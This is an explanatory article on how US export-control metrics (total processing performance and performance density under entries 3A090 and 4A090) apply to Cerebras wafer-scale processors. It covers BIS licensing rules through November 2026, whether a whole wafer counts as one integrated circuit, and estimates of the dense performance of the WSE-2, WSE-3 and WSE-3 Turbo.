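# How US chip export-control metrics apply to wafer-scale processors

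## The export rules for AI chips and the processors that fill a wafer

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get the government's permission before sending certain processors abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes their purpose as limiting China-based companies' access to the computing power that frontier AI needs. Whether the rules cover a chip depends mainly on two numbers, both calculated per integrated circuit: how much arithmetic the circuit can do, and how much it can do per square millimetre of silicon. An ordinary processor is about the size of a large postage stamp. The California company Cerebras Systems sells one more than fifty times larger, a single piece of silicon that covers most of a wafer the size of a dinner plate. One of its big customers is G42, an AI company in the United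 Arab Emirates (UAE). Rules based on per-circuit measurements may produce odd results when one circuit is that large, and US officials have had to apply them to real shipments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An export licence is permission from BIS to export a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

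The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with US technology, which matters here because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors of both Cerebras and Nvidia.

Exporters can ship an item that requires a licence if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves their application. BIS reviews applications under a policy that it sets for each kind of item and destination, which can range from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain semiconductors bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though they still needed a licence.

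### The control entries and their thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, and gives each kind of item a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. The controls date from October 2022, and BIS gave them roughly their present form a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

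A computer falls under 4A090 because of the chips inside it, so the status of a CS-3, the machine in which Cerebras sells its third wafer-scale processor, depends on the status of that processor. The same applies to items listed under other codes for reasons such as encryption if they contain a 3A090 chip. BIS marks these items with ".z" after the code and controls them alongside 4A090 computers.

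Total processing performance (TPP) is a circuit's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the inputs and summed over every processing unit on the circuit. Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", which is the area in square millimetres of all logic dies with non-planar transistors (the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories make). BIS added the density test to stop buyers from avoiding the TPP threshold by using a larger number of smaller chips.

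The full text of 3A090, as BIS reprinted it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), sets these thresholds:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |
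| Exempt from 3A090.a and 3A090.b | under 4,800, if the chip is not designed or marketed for data centres | any |

A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. From there up, density makes no difference and neither does the market the chip is meant for. Below 4,800, both matter. The exemption is there for things like gaming graphics cards, which can be fast without being of much use in a data centre. (There is also a 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory, which plays no part in classifying a processor.)

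In the 2025 text, data-centre chips in 3A090.b, but not those in 3A090.a, can qualify for the licence exceptions NAC and ACA, which let an exporter ship under set conditions without an individual licence.

When a chip factory or packaging firm exports a logic chip made with an advanced process, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a data-centre chip. One way for the firm to overcome this presumption is to attest that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. Cerebras's current wafers hold 4 trillion, more than 130 times as many, so they can't qualify this way. The firm can also overcome the presumption with a datasheet or attestation of TPP and density from a chip designer that BIS has approved or authorised.

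BIS apparently kept these thresholds unchanged during 2026, though it changed many of the rules around them. Its July rule on the UAE changed the destinations for 3A090.b but not the performance figures. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in the November rule covers destinations, data centres, factories and the repeal of older provisions, and includes no new TPP or density figure.

### Where a chip needs a licence

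The EAR sort destinations into country groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, and A:6 contains other friendly destinations. The D groups contain destinations of concern. D:1 covers national security, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several groups.

For about eighteen months, the written control on 3A090.a chips was much wider than the one BIS applied. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export these chips to any destination in the world. On 13 May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations.

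BIS said in its July 2026 Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, that following its guidance of 13 May 2025 and 31 May 2026 it was enforcing the licence requirement in only two situations. The first was a shipment to a destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The second was a shipment to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Shipments to a Chinese firm's data centre therefore needed a licence whether it was in Germany or Shanghai.

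The gap between text and practice closed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. (Readers who open it will find "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they expect "AI"; an executive order requires the substitution.) The rule formally rescinds the worldwide requirement and adds some new ones. Since then, an exporter of 3A090.a chips, or of computers that contain them, needs a licence in these cases:

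- The destination is in D:1, D:4 or D:5 and not also in A:5 or A:6.
- The destination is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- The recipient, anywhere in the world, has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies of that kind.

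The UAE moved into group A:5 in July, but BIS kept a licence requirement for it, with a list of approved recipients.

The data-centre control is a new kind of control. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the older position to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips that it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the purpose of the new rule is to close that route.

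"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That threshold equals 2,500 chips with 4,800 TPP each, the level at which a chip becomes controlled. The rules now use TPP in two ways. TPP per circuit determines whether a chip is controlled, and the total over many circuits determines how much computing power a foreign customer may rent before a licence may be needed. Only the per-circuit use depends on what counts as one circuit.

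### Dies, wafers and the reticle limit

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 300 millimetres across in modern plants. A lithography machine uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the wafer, one rectangular field at a time, until the wafer is full. The largest field it can print at once, called the reticle limit, is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, pieces of silicon that each have their own circuit.

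An ordinary die therefore cannot be larger than the reticle limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, comes close at 814 square millimetres. The later B200 reaches about 1,600 square millimetres by joining two dies in one package.

Cerebras makes a single processor from each wafer instead of cutting it into many chips. The lithography machine still prints one field at a time, but extra wiring connects the fields across the narrow strips where a saw would otherwise cut. The wafer is trimmed to a square about 215 millimetres on a side, roughly the largest that fits on the disc. Its area is 46,225 square millimetres, equal to 54 full reticle fields and about 65 per cent of the wafer's surface. Every wafer has some defects, so Cerebras builds in spare cores and routes around the bad ones, which is how AnandTech's launch report, *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*, could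 put "100% Yield" in its headline.

### How a wafer-scale processor differs from a GPU

Wafer-scale processors are much larger than graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, but where they keep their memory matters just as much to how they work. Nvidia's H100 keeps a model's parameters in 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, in stacks beside the die, and reads them at about 3 terabytes per second. Cerebras's WSE-3 replaces these stacks with 44 gigabytes of SRAM, a fast kind of memory that sits on the silicon next to the cores. The cores read it at 21 petabytes per second, about 7,000 times the H100's rate.

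Large models do not fit in the wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory. For training, Cerebras keeps the parameters in a separate memory cabinet called MemoryX and streams them onto the wafer. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) explains that the whole wafer typically works on one layer of the network for all the data, then moves on to the next. A group of GPUs instead splits up the model, and the chips exchange results over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. In the Cerebras system, much of that exchange takes place within the wafer.

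Cerebras announced its newest wafer, the WSE-3 Turbo, in August 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026), it is the WSE-3 design at about twice the clock speed, with the same cores, memory and manufacturing process. Each CS-4, a rack-sized machine, holds three of them. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026), Cerebras promised the first shipments that quarter.

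The table compares the Cerebras processors with two of Nvidia's, the H100 and the Blackwell-generation B200. Speeds are in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) on 16-bit numbers.

| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area (mm²) | 46,225 | 46,225 | 46,225 | 814 | about 1,600 |
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm | 4 nm | 4 nm |
| Cores | 850,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 16,896 | not listed |
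| Advertised speed, sparse | 75 | 125 | 250 | about 2 | about 4.5 |
| On-chip memory | 40 GB | 44 GB | 44 GB | 0.05 GB | not listed |
| Off-chip links | not listed | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

Core counts are a poor way to compare Cerebras and Nvidia chips because the two companies' cores differ. The speeds need even more care because they are all "sparse" figures, which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The export rules use "dense" figures, which count only the work the chip does when it skips nothing. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* marks the Turbo's 250 petaflops as sparse in an easily missed footnote. The WSE-2 figure is also a little uncertain, because The Next Platform, a trade publication, wrote in 2024 that the WSE-3 does twice the work of the WSE-2, which would put the WSE-2 nearer 62 petaflops than 75.

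Mixing sparse and dense figures distorts comparisons. Kundu and colleagues report that a rack of two CS-3 machines has 7.8 times the 16-bit speed of a rack of 32 H100s, but they use a sparse figure for Cerebras and a dense one for the H100. With sparse figures for both, the ratio is about 3.9.

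## Whether a whole wafer counts as one integrated circuit

Both thresholds apply to one integrated circuit at a time, so the status of a Cerebras wafer depends on whether it counts as one circuit or many. If the wafer is one circuit, it falls under 3A090.a once its total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800, which takes 0.3 petaflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic. The wafer has the area of 54 reticle fields. If each field's worth of silicon were a separate circuit, the wafer would need 16.2 petaflops before each circuit reached a TPP of 4,800. Below that, its status would depend on performance density.

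Under the best reading of the rules, a whole wafer counts as one integrated circuit. BIS doesn't seem to have said so publicly, but this follows fairly directly from its definitions.

### What the EAR mean by an integrated circuit

The EAR don't define "integrated circuit" on its own. In a note to 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers readers to an older entry, 3A001.a, for examples. The note there lists types of circuit, including monolithic, hybrid and multichip ones, and BIS defines each type in part 772 of the EAR, *Definitions of Terms*. The table summarizes the relevant definitions as of August 2026.

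| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Monolithic integrated circuit | Circuit elements, such as transistors, formed in or on "a single semiconducting piece of material", that "can be considered as indivisibly associated" and perform the function or functions of a circuit |
| Multichip integrated circuit | Two or more monolithic integrated circuits bonded to a common substrate |
| Hybrid integrated circuit | Integrated circuits, alone or with other parts, connected by typical chip-making methods to perform a function. At least one device is unencapsulated, and the whole is replaceable as a unit and does not normally come apart |
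| Substrate | A sheet of base material, with or without wiring, on or within which circuits or separate components can sit |
| Electronic assembly | Electronic components, which may include integrated circuits, connected to perform a function, replaceable as a unit and "normally capable of being disassembled" |

None of these definitions sets a maximum size or a maximum number of transistors or cores. BIS does include sizes in other definitions, such as the one for "supercomputer" in the same list, which requires a certain speed within 41,600 cubic feet. So the integrated circuit definitions don't rule out a circuit the size of a dinner plate, though one that large is unusual.

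The main difference between a hybrid circuit and an electronic assembly is that an assembly can normally be disassembled. For wafers, this distinction matters more than size.

### The argument for one circuit

The argument goes like this:

1. The wafer is a single piece of semiconductor.
2. Its circuit elements are indivisibly associated.
3. They perform the functions of a circuit.
4. The wafer is therefore a monolithic integrated circuit.
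5. An exporter has to add up TPP over every processing unit on an integrated circuit, and so over the whole wafer.

Cerebras trims the round wafer to a square, leaving one continuous piece of silicon. BIS calls such a piece a "chip" in the definition, where the word does not imply that the piece is small.

The second premise is the most open to dispute, because "can be considered" leaves room for judgement. Sawing a finished wafer into pieces would cut wires that the processor needs, just as sawing an ordinary die in half would. BIS similarly defines a "part" as something that people can't normally take apart without destroying it or impairing its intended use. That definition has a different purpose, but it seems a sensible guide to what "indivisibly" means.

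Cerebras's wafer has spare cores, so it still works when some cores are dead. That doesn't show that the wafer is divisible, because a core the wafer can do without may still be inseparable from the rest. Nvidia also sells GPUs with some of their cores switched off, and those are still single chips.

The third premise is easy to satisfy. A circuit may have several functions, so the premise would hold even if a customer ran unrelated jobs on different regions of the wafer. And in training, the regions typically all work on the same layer of the network.

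3A090 covers circuits with "one or more digital processing units". A circuit's TPP is the sum of the TPPs of its processing units, TPP₁ + TPP₂ + … + TPPₙ, and BIS sets no upper limit on n, the number of units. The WSE-3 therefore has the same total TPP whether each core counts as a processing unit (n = 900,000) or the whole wafer counts as one (n = 1).

### The objection from reticle fields

Anyone dividing the wafer into smaller circuits would probably start with the reticle fields, because they are connected by extra wiring across the saw lines. One could say that Cerebras makes a few dozen fairly ordinary chips and wires them together.

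The definition of a monolithic integrated circuit doesn't depend on how many exposures the factory used, so patterning a wafer one field at a time doesn't make each field a separate circuit. Even on ordinary wafers, field edges aren't a reliable guide to where circuits end, since one field often holds several small dies.

Even if BIS accepted the objection and treated each field as its own integrated circuit, the wafer would fit the definition of a *hybrid* integrated circuit quite well. The fields are connected by typical chip-making methods and have no packages of their own, and the wafer would be replaced as a unit and can't normally be disassembled. A hybrid circuit counts as one integrated circuit, so the exporter would still add up TPP over the whole wafer.

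(The multichip definition fits less well. It calls for circuits "bonded" to a substrate, and the fields are part of the silicon itself.)

To avoid summing performance across the whole wafer, an exporter would have to show that the wafer is an electronic assembly, whose circuits count separately. That seems hard to argue, because an electronic assembly can normally be disassembled and the wafer is a single sheet of silicon.

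### BIS guidance on packages with several dies

BIS has given some guidance on products that combine several dies, though it deals with measuring area. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), the agency told exporters to do the following when they work out performance density:

- Count the whole of a "nonseparable" logic die, including any memory on it.
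- For chiplets, which are small dies designed to share a package, add up the areas of all the logic chiplets in the package that have non-planar transistors.
- For logic dies stacked on top of each other, count every level.
- Leave out high-bandwidth memory, because it isn't logic.

These answers imply that TPP also applies to the package as a whole, since dividing one chiplet's TPP by the combined area of all the chiplets would make no sense.

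In the same FAQs, BIS describes a chiplet as "a tiny integrated circuit", so one integrated circuit can be part of a larger one. This is another reason to doubt the objection from reticle fields, because the wafer can be an integrated circuit even if each field is one too. The fields are also joined more closely than chiplets are, so it would be strange for BIS to add up the chiplets in a package but not the fields on a single piece of silicon.

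Packaging can change a die's export-control status. In its January 2025 rule on due diligence, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a customer who orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than would alert the factory. The customer then has a packaging company build it into a product that exceeds the 3A090 thresholds.

None of this guidance mentions wafer-scale processors, and BIS appears to have published nothing on how 3A090 applies to them. It may have answered the question privately, since a company can ask BIS to classify a product or give an advisory opinion.

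One small public hint is that the January 2025 rule lists Cerebras, along with Nvidia and AMD, among 33 approved designers of integrated circuits. This suggests that BIS considers what Cerebras designs to be integrated circuits, but it's weak evidence about how BIS counts them, because the list also includes companies like Boeing. Approval also doesn't free the wafer from control, since an approved designer's datasheet helps a factory only if it shows that the circuit is outside 3A090.a.

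### Ordinary wafers and circuit boards

An uncut wafer of GPUs is many circuits, and the same argument does not make it one. It is also a single piece of semiconductor, but the other two premises fail. The dies have no wiring that makes them work together, the factory intends to saw them apart, and the wafer as a whole performs no function.

If BIS added up TPP across ordinary wafers, the results would be absurd. A wafer with 500 phone processors, each with a TPP of 300, would have a total TPP of 150,000. That is about 31 times the 3A090.a threshold, though none of the chips comes close to it.

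The January 2025 rule seems to rely on the narrower reading, since its 30-billion-transistor test applies to the final *packaged* circuit. If each of those phone processors had 15 billion transistors, it would pass easily, but the wafer would have 7.5 trillion. Hardly any advanced wafer could pass if BIS counted the whole wafer as one circuit.

A company presumably can't avoid the controls by shipping GPUs before they are cut from the wafer. Under a long-standing note in the US control list, exporters must assess wafers, "finished or unfinished", against the thresholds for general-purpose circuits once the wafer's function has been determined. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department has a similar note in its list. The notes don't refer to 3A090, but the same approach presumably applies, so a wafer of GPU dies needs a licence wherever one of the dies would.

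A circuit board with several packaged chips is an electronic assembly, because the chips are connected to do a job and a technician can normally remove them. Each package counts separately. A board with eight chips of 1,500 TPP each has 12,000 in total, but no chip on it reaches 1,600, the lowest TPP in any of the 3A090 thresholds for processors. If a manufacturer put the same eight dies into one package, that package would be a single integrated circuit with a TPP of 12,000, well over the 4,800 threshold.

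| Item | Does it normally come apart? | What the exporter adds TPP over |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafer-scale processor | No | The whole wafer |
| Uncut wafer of single-die GPUs | Yes, a saw separates the dies | Each die |
| Several logic dies in one package | No | The whole package |
| Board with several packaged chips | Yes | Each package |

System-on-wafer products, which combine many separately made dies on a wafer-sized base, are harder to classify because they have features of both a package and a board.

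### From the wafer to the CS-3

Cerebras's customers mostly deal with complete machines, which fall under 4A090 because of the chips inside them. One chip that reaches the 3A090 limits is enough, and the exporter doesn't add up performance across chips. A bare WSE-3 that meets the 3A090.a threshold is a 3A090.a item, and the CS-3 built around it is a 4A090.a item. A CS-4 rack with three wafers is a 4A090.a item for the same reason, and would be even with one wafer.

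Conversely, a chip that is exempt from 3A090 because it isn't meant for data centres doesn't bring the computer containing it under 4A090.

The ".z" items, such as some servers with encryption features, belong in two places on the control list. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip controls, its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) explained that certain encryption products that met the 3A090 or 4A090 parameters had to satisfy both sets of requirements. At that point, a general clause covered any other item on the list that met the parameters. A year later, BIS (2023) replaced that clause with ".z" paragraphs in nine entries, so that exporters could see which kinds of product were affected. The nine entries include general-purpose electronics, several kinds of computer, and encryption hardware and software.

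If a CS-3 has encryption features that put it in one of those entries, it becomes a ".z" item there and is subject to both the encryption and the AI chip requirements. BIS has applied its more recent policies in the same way. In May 2026 it issued guidance on licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) says the guidance covers every advanced computing item containing a 3A090.a circuit, including ".z" items, not only chips and computers in the main entries.

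## The total processing performance of a whole wafer

If a wafer counts as one integrated circuit, its total processing performance (TPP) is the sum over its hundreds of thousands of cores. For the WSE-3, that sum is about 250,000, more than fifty times the 4,800 threshold at which 3A090.a covers a chip regardless of its area. The number is an estimate because BIS uses dense speed and Cerebras advertises only a sparse speed for the WSE-3.

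### The formula, worked on an H100

In the technical notes to 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP as follows:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the circuit**

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations take up most of a neural network's running time. Chip makers count each one as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. The speed printed on the datasheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS.

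The bit length is the size of the larger input to the multiplication. The size of the running total doesn't matter, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits has a bit length of 16. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and uses the highest.

Take Nvidia's H100. Kundu and colleagues list a rack of 32 H100s at 32 petaflops on 16-bit numbers and 64 petaflops on 8-bit numbers. That is 1,000 and 2,000 trillion operations per second for each chip, in round numbers:

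- At 16 bits, TPP = 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000.
- At 8 bits, TPP = 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000.

The H100's TPP is therefore 3.3 times the threshold. The two results match because the H100 does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out the difference. A faster low-precision mode raises a chip's TPP only if the speed grows by a larger factor than the bit length shrinks.

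### The WSE-2

*Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, Gwennap's report from the 2022 Hot Chips processor conference, gives the WSE-2's dense performance as 7,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The wafer's TPP is therefore 2 × 3,750 × 16 = 120,000, which is 25 times the threshold.

This agrees with what researchers have written about the hardware. A processor's peak speed is the number of cores, times the operations each core does per clock cycle, times the number of cycles per second:

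- **Cores:** the WSE-2 has 850,000.
- **Operations per cycle:** *TensorFlow as a DSL for stencil-based computation* (2022) describes a core in the first-generation wafer that does four 16-bit multiply-accumulates at once, or eight operations. According to The Next Platform, the WSE-2 kept this four-wide design.
- **Clock:** *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) gives 1.1 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.1 billion cycles per second.

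850,000 × 8 × 1.1 billion is 7,480 trillion, almost exactly Gwennap's figure.

The 16-bit mode determines the TPP because the other modes give lower results. The first-generation core does two multiply-accumulates per cycle when it multiplies in 16 bits and adds in 32, and one operation per cycle in full 32-bit arithmetic. If the WSE-2 kept those rates, its TPP would be about 60,000 in the mixed mode and at most 60,000 in the 32-bit mode.

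Cerebras advertises 75 petaflops for the WSE-2, ten times the dense figure. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that Cerebras assumed a sparsity ratio of 10:1, meaning that nine out of ten multiplications involve a zero and the wafer skips them. They reproduce Cerebras material from Hot Chips 2023 that shows the same tenfold difference between the sparse and dense figures.

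### The missing dense figure for the WSE-3

Cerebras (2024) announced the WSE-3 with "125 petaflops of peak AI performance", a sparse figure that would give a TPP of 125,000 × 16 = 2,000,000. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Cerebras has disclosed no dense equivalent. Gwennap writes that the company previously withheld its chips' speed for years because the number, though large, compared poorly with GPUs per watt and per unit of area.

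There are several ways to estimate the dense speed, and they mostly agree.

One way is to undo the sparsity assumption. Xie and colleagues say that Cerebras assumed a ratio of 8:1 for the WSE-3, which gives 15.6 petaflops and a TPP of 250,000. That ratio fits the claim in the launch announcement, reprinted in CIO and Leader's *Cerebras Systems Unveils World’s Fastest AI Chip with Whopping 4 Trillion Transistors*, that skipping zeros speeds up training "by up to 8x". Others use the older ratio. XPU.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2’s FP16 Performance* (2024) says the WSE-3 figure includes a tenfold multiple for sparsity, which would mean 12.5 petaflops and a TPP of 200,000.

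The 8:1 ratio looks more likely, because Cerebras also said that the WSE-3 has twice the performance of the WSE-2. Twice 7.5 petaflops is 15, close to 15.6 and well above 12.5. A change of ratio would also explain why the advertised speed rose only from 75 to 125 petaflops when performance had supposedly doubled.

The other way is to calculate the number from the hardware, as for the WSE-2. The WSE-3 has 900,000 cores, and The Next Platform reports that its arithmetic units are eight-wide, up from four, so each core can do 16 operations per cycle. The calculation also needs the clock speed, which Cerebras hasn't published.

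The wafer's memory bandwidth gives a clue. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) reports that each WSE-3 core can move 192 bits, or 24 bytes, to and from its memory in each cycle. ServeTheHome lists the total bandwidth of a CS-3 as 21.6 petabytes per second. Dividing that by 900,000 cores and 24 bytes gives 1.0 billion cycles per second, so:

900,000 cores × 16 operations × 1.0 GHz = 14.4 petaflops, for a TPP of 230,400.

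This method probably gives a slightly low answer. *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026) describes the WSE-2's cores as having the same 192-bit access, and for that chip the method gives a clock of 0.98 GHz, about 10% below the 1.1 GHz in the literature. A WSE-3 running at 1.1 GHz would reach 15.8 petaflops.

Two published guesses at the clock speed are higher. The Next Platform suggested that the WSE-3 runs about 5 per cent faster than the WSE-2, or at roughly 1.16 GHz. The Register, a technology news site, estimated 1.4 GHz, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. The second guess is hard to reconcile with Cerebras's claim that the WSE-3 is twice as fast as the WSE-2, because a 1.4 GHz clock would make it about 2.7 times as fast.

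| Basis for the estimate | Dense 16-bit speed (petaflops) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed ÷ 10 | 12.5 | 200,000 |
| Hardware at 1.0 GHz | 14.4 | 230,000 |
| Twice the WSE-2 | 15 | 240,000 |
| Advertised speed ÷ 8 | 15.6 | 250,000 |
| Hardware at 1.16 GHz | 16.6 | 266,000 |
| Hardware at 1.4 GHz | 20.2 | 323,000 |

The best single estimate of TPP is 250,000, which corresponds to a clock speed of about 1.09 GHz, nearly the same as the WSE-2's. An independent measurement would be better evidence, but outside researchers have had little data to work with. *DABench-LLM* (2026), a benchmarking study, used the older CS-2 because chip-level data for the CS-3 wasn't public.

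All of these estimates use 16-bit arithmetic. As with the H100, an 8-bit mode would raise the TPP only if it ran more than twice as fast. XPU.pub noted at the launch that Cerebras hadn't disclosed any support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. It estimated that 32-bit arithmetic would run at a quarter of the speed, which would halve the TPP.

The WSE-3 Turbo's clock is twice as fast, so its dense speed should be about 31 petaflops and its TPP about 500,000. The Next Web gives a dense speed of 25 petaflops, a tenth of the advertised 250, which would make the TPP 400,000.

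### Which speed the technical notes call for

BIS deals with the choice of speed in two technical notes, and for Cerebras they seem to point in different directions.

In note 2, BIS tells exporters to calculate MacTOPS at the "maximum value theoretically possible", and assumes that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. (The 2023 text reads "in annual or brochure", presumably a slip.) Cerebras's highest claim for the WSE-3 is 125 petaflops. Under note 3, if a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, its TPP is the value for dense ones.

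The two notes are easy to apply together to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia publishes both dense and sparse speeds for the H100, so an exporter uses the highest dense one. Cerebras's brochures list only the sparse speed. Someone who applied note 2 alone would calculate a TPP of 2,000,000 for the WSE-3, eight times the dense value.

The dense value is almost certainly the right one. Note 3 addresses exactly this situation, while note 2 is a general rule about where to find a chip's peak speed. With no dense claim to look up, the exporter can go back to the first part of note 2 and calculate the theoretical maximum from the hardware. (Cerebras, unlike everyone else, knows its own clock speed, so it can do this without the detective work above.)

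The definition of MacTOPS also supports this. MacTOPS measures multiply-accumulate operations per second, and multiplications that the wafer skips don't count. A Cerebras core starts work when data reaches it, and the system can leave out the zeros. If seven out of eight numbers are zero, the job takes about an eighth of the time, but the core still does the same number of multiplications per second.

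Counting skipped operations creates a practical problem, because a sparse speed partly reflects an assumption about the customer's neural network. The Next Platform puts the gain from sparsity on Cerebras machines at 2 to 10 times, depending on the data. If BIS accepted sparse speeds, a manufacturer could change its chip's TPP by assuming a different share of zeros. Cerebras seems to have changed its assumption between the WSE-2 and the WSE-3.

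None of this affects whether a WSE-3 is controlled, because 250,000 and 2,000,000 are both far above 4,800. It could matter for the data-centre rule of November 2026, which applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP. The table shows how many processors it takes to exceed that total, assuming BIS counts TPP the same way under that rule.

| | TPP, dense | Processors to pass 12,000,000 | TPP, sparse | Processors to pass 12,000,000 |
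|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | 751 | 32,000 | 376 |
| WSE-2 | 120,000 | 101 | 1,200,000 | 11 |
| WSE-3 | 250,000 | 49 | 2,000,000 | 7 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 500,000 | 25 | 4,000,000 | 4 |

A data centre would be exactly at the limit with eight CS-4 racks of three wafers each if TPP is calculated from dense speeds, but would reach it with one rack if sparse speeds are used. The smaller disagreement about the sparsity ratio also changes the number of wafers needed to pass the limit, which is 61 instead of 49 if the WSE-3's TPP is 200,000.

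### Clock speeds that operators can change

A wafer's clock speed isn't fixed, so it is somewhat unclear what performance is "theoretically possible". *Wafer-Scale Fast Fourier Transforms* (2022) reports measurements on a CS-2 running at 850 megahertz (MHz). At that clock speed, the peak would be 5.8 petaflops and the TPP about 92,000. *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* (2022) reports a performance gain of about 30 per cent from adjusting a Cerebras wafer's clock, current and voltage.

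Running a wafer slowly doesn't lower its TPP, because BIS uses the theoretical maximum. It's less clear what that maximum is. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) describes the Turbo as the same silicon as the WSE-3 with much more power and better cooling. One could argue that every WSE-3 therefore has a theoretical maximum near the Turbo's, and so a TPP of 500,000.

The speed that the manufacturer advertises for a product, which is the claim in note 2, gives exporters a reference point. Any chip can run faster with enough power and cooling, so without this figure exporters would have to guess how far an engineer could push each one. For Cerebras, they must first convert the advertised speed from sparse to dense. On this approach, the WSE-3 and the Turbo have different TPPs even though the silicon is the same.

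### Spare and disabled cores

A WSE-3 has 970,000 cores including spares, according to Xie, Nanos and Kan, and Cerebras enables 900,000 of them. BIS tells exporters to add up TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", which, read literally, could include the other 70,000. Including them would raise the TPP by 8 per cent, to about 269,000.

Whether the extra cores should count probably depends on whether anyone could switch them on. A defective core can't add to the wafer's theoretical maximum speed. Cerebras orders a custom set of masks for the upper metal layers of each batch of wafers, so that the wiring avoids the bad cores. A customer can't rewire a finished wafer, and it would be odd to count a core with no usable connection to the rest.

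Working cores that the manufacturer has only locked in software are a different case, because if they didn't count, a company could export a chip below the threshold and later send the customer an unlocking code. BIS doesn't discuss either case in the notes. It refers exporters to the manufacturer's claimed speed, which for the WSE-3 is based on 900,000 cores, so it seems natural to count the enabled cores.

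The WSE-2's TPP should probably include cores that are unavailable to a user's program, because they are still processing units on the circuit. According to *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures*, programmers can use only 750,000 of the 850,000 cores that Cerebras advertises for the CS-2. Counting only those would reduce the WSE-2's TPP to about 106,000.

Even with every choice made in the exporter's favour, a WSE-2 with 750,000 cores running at 850 MHz has a TPP of about 82,000, or 17 times the threshold.

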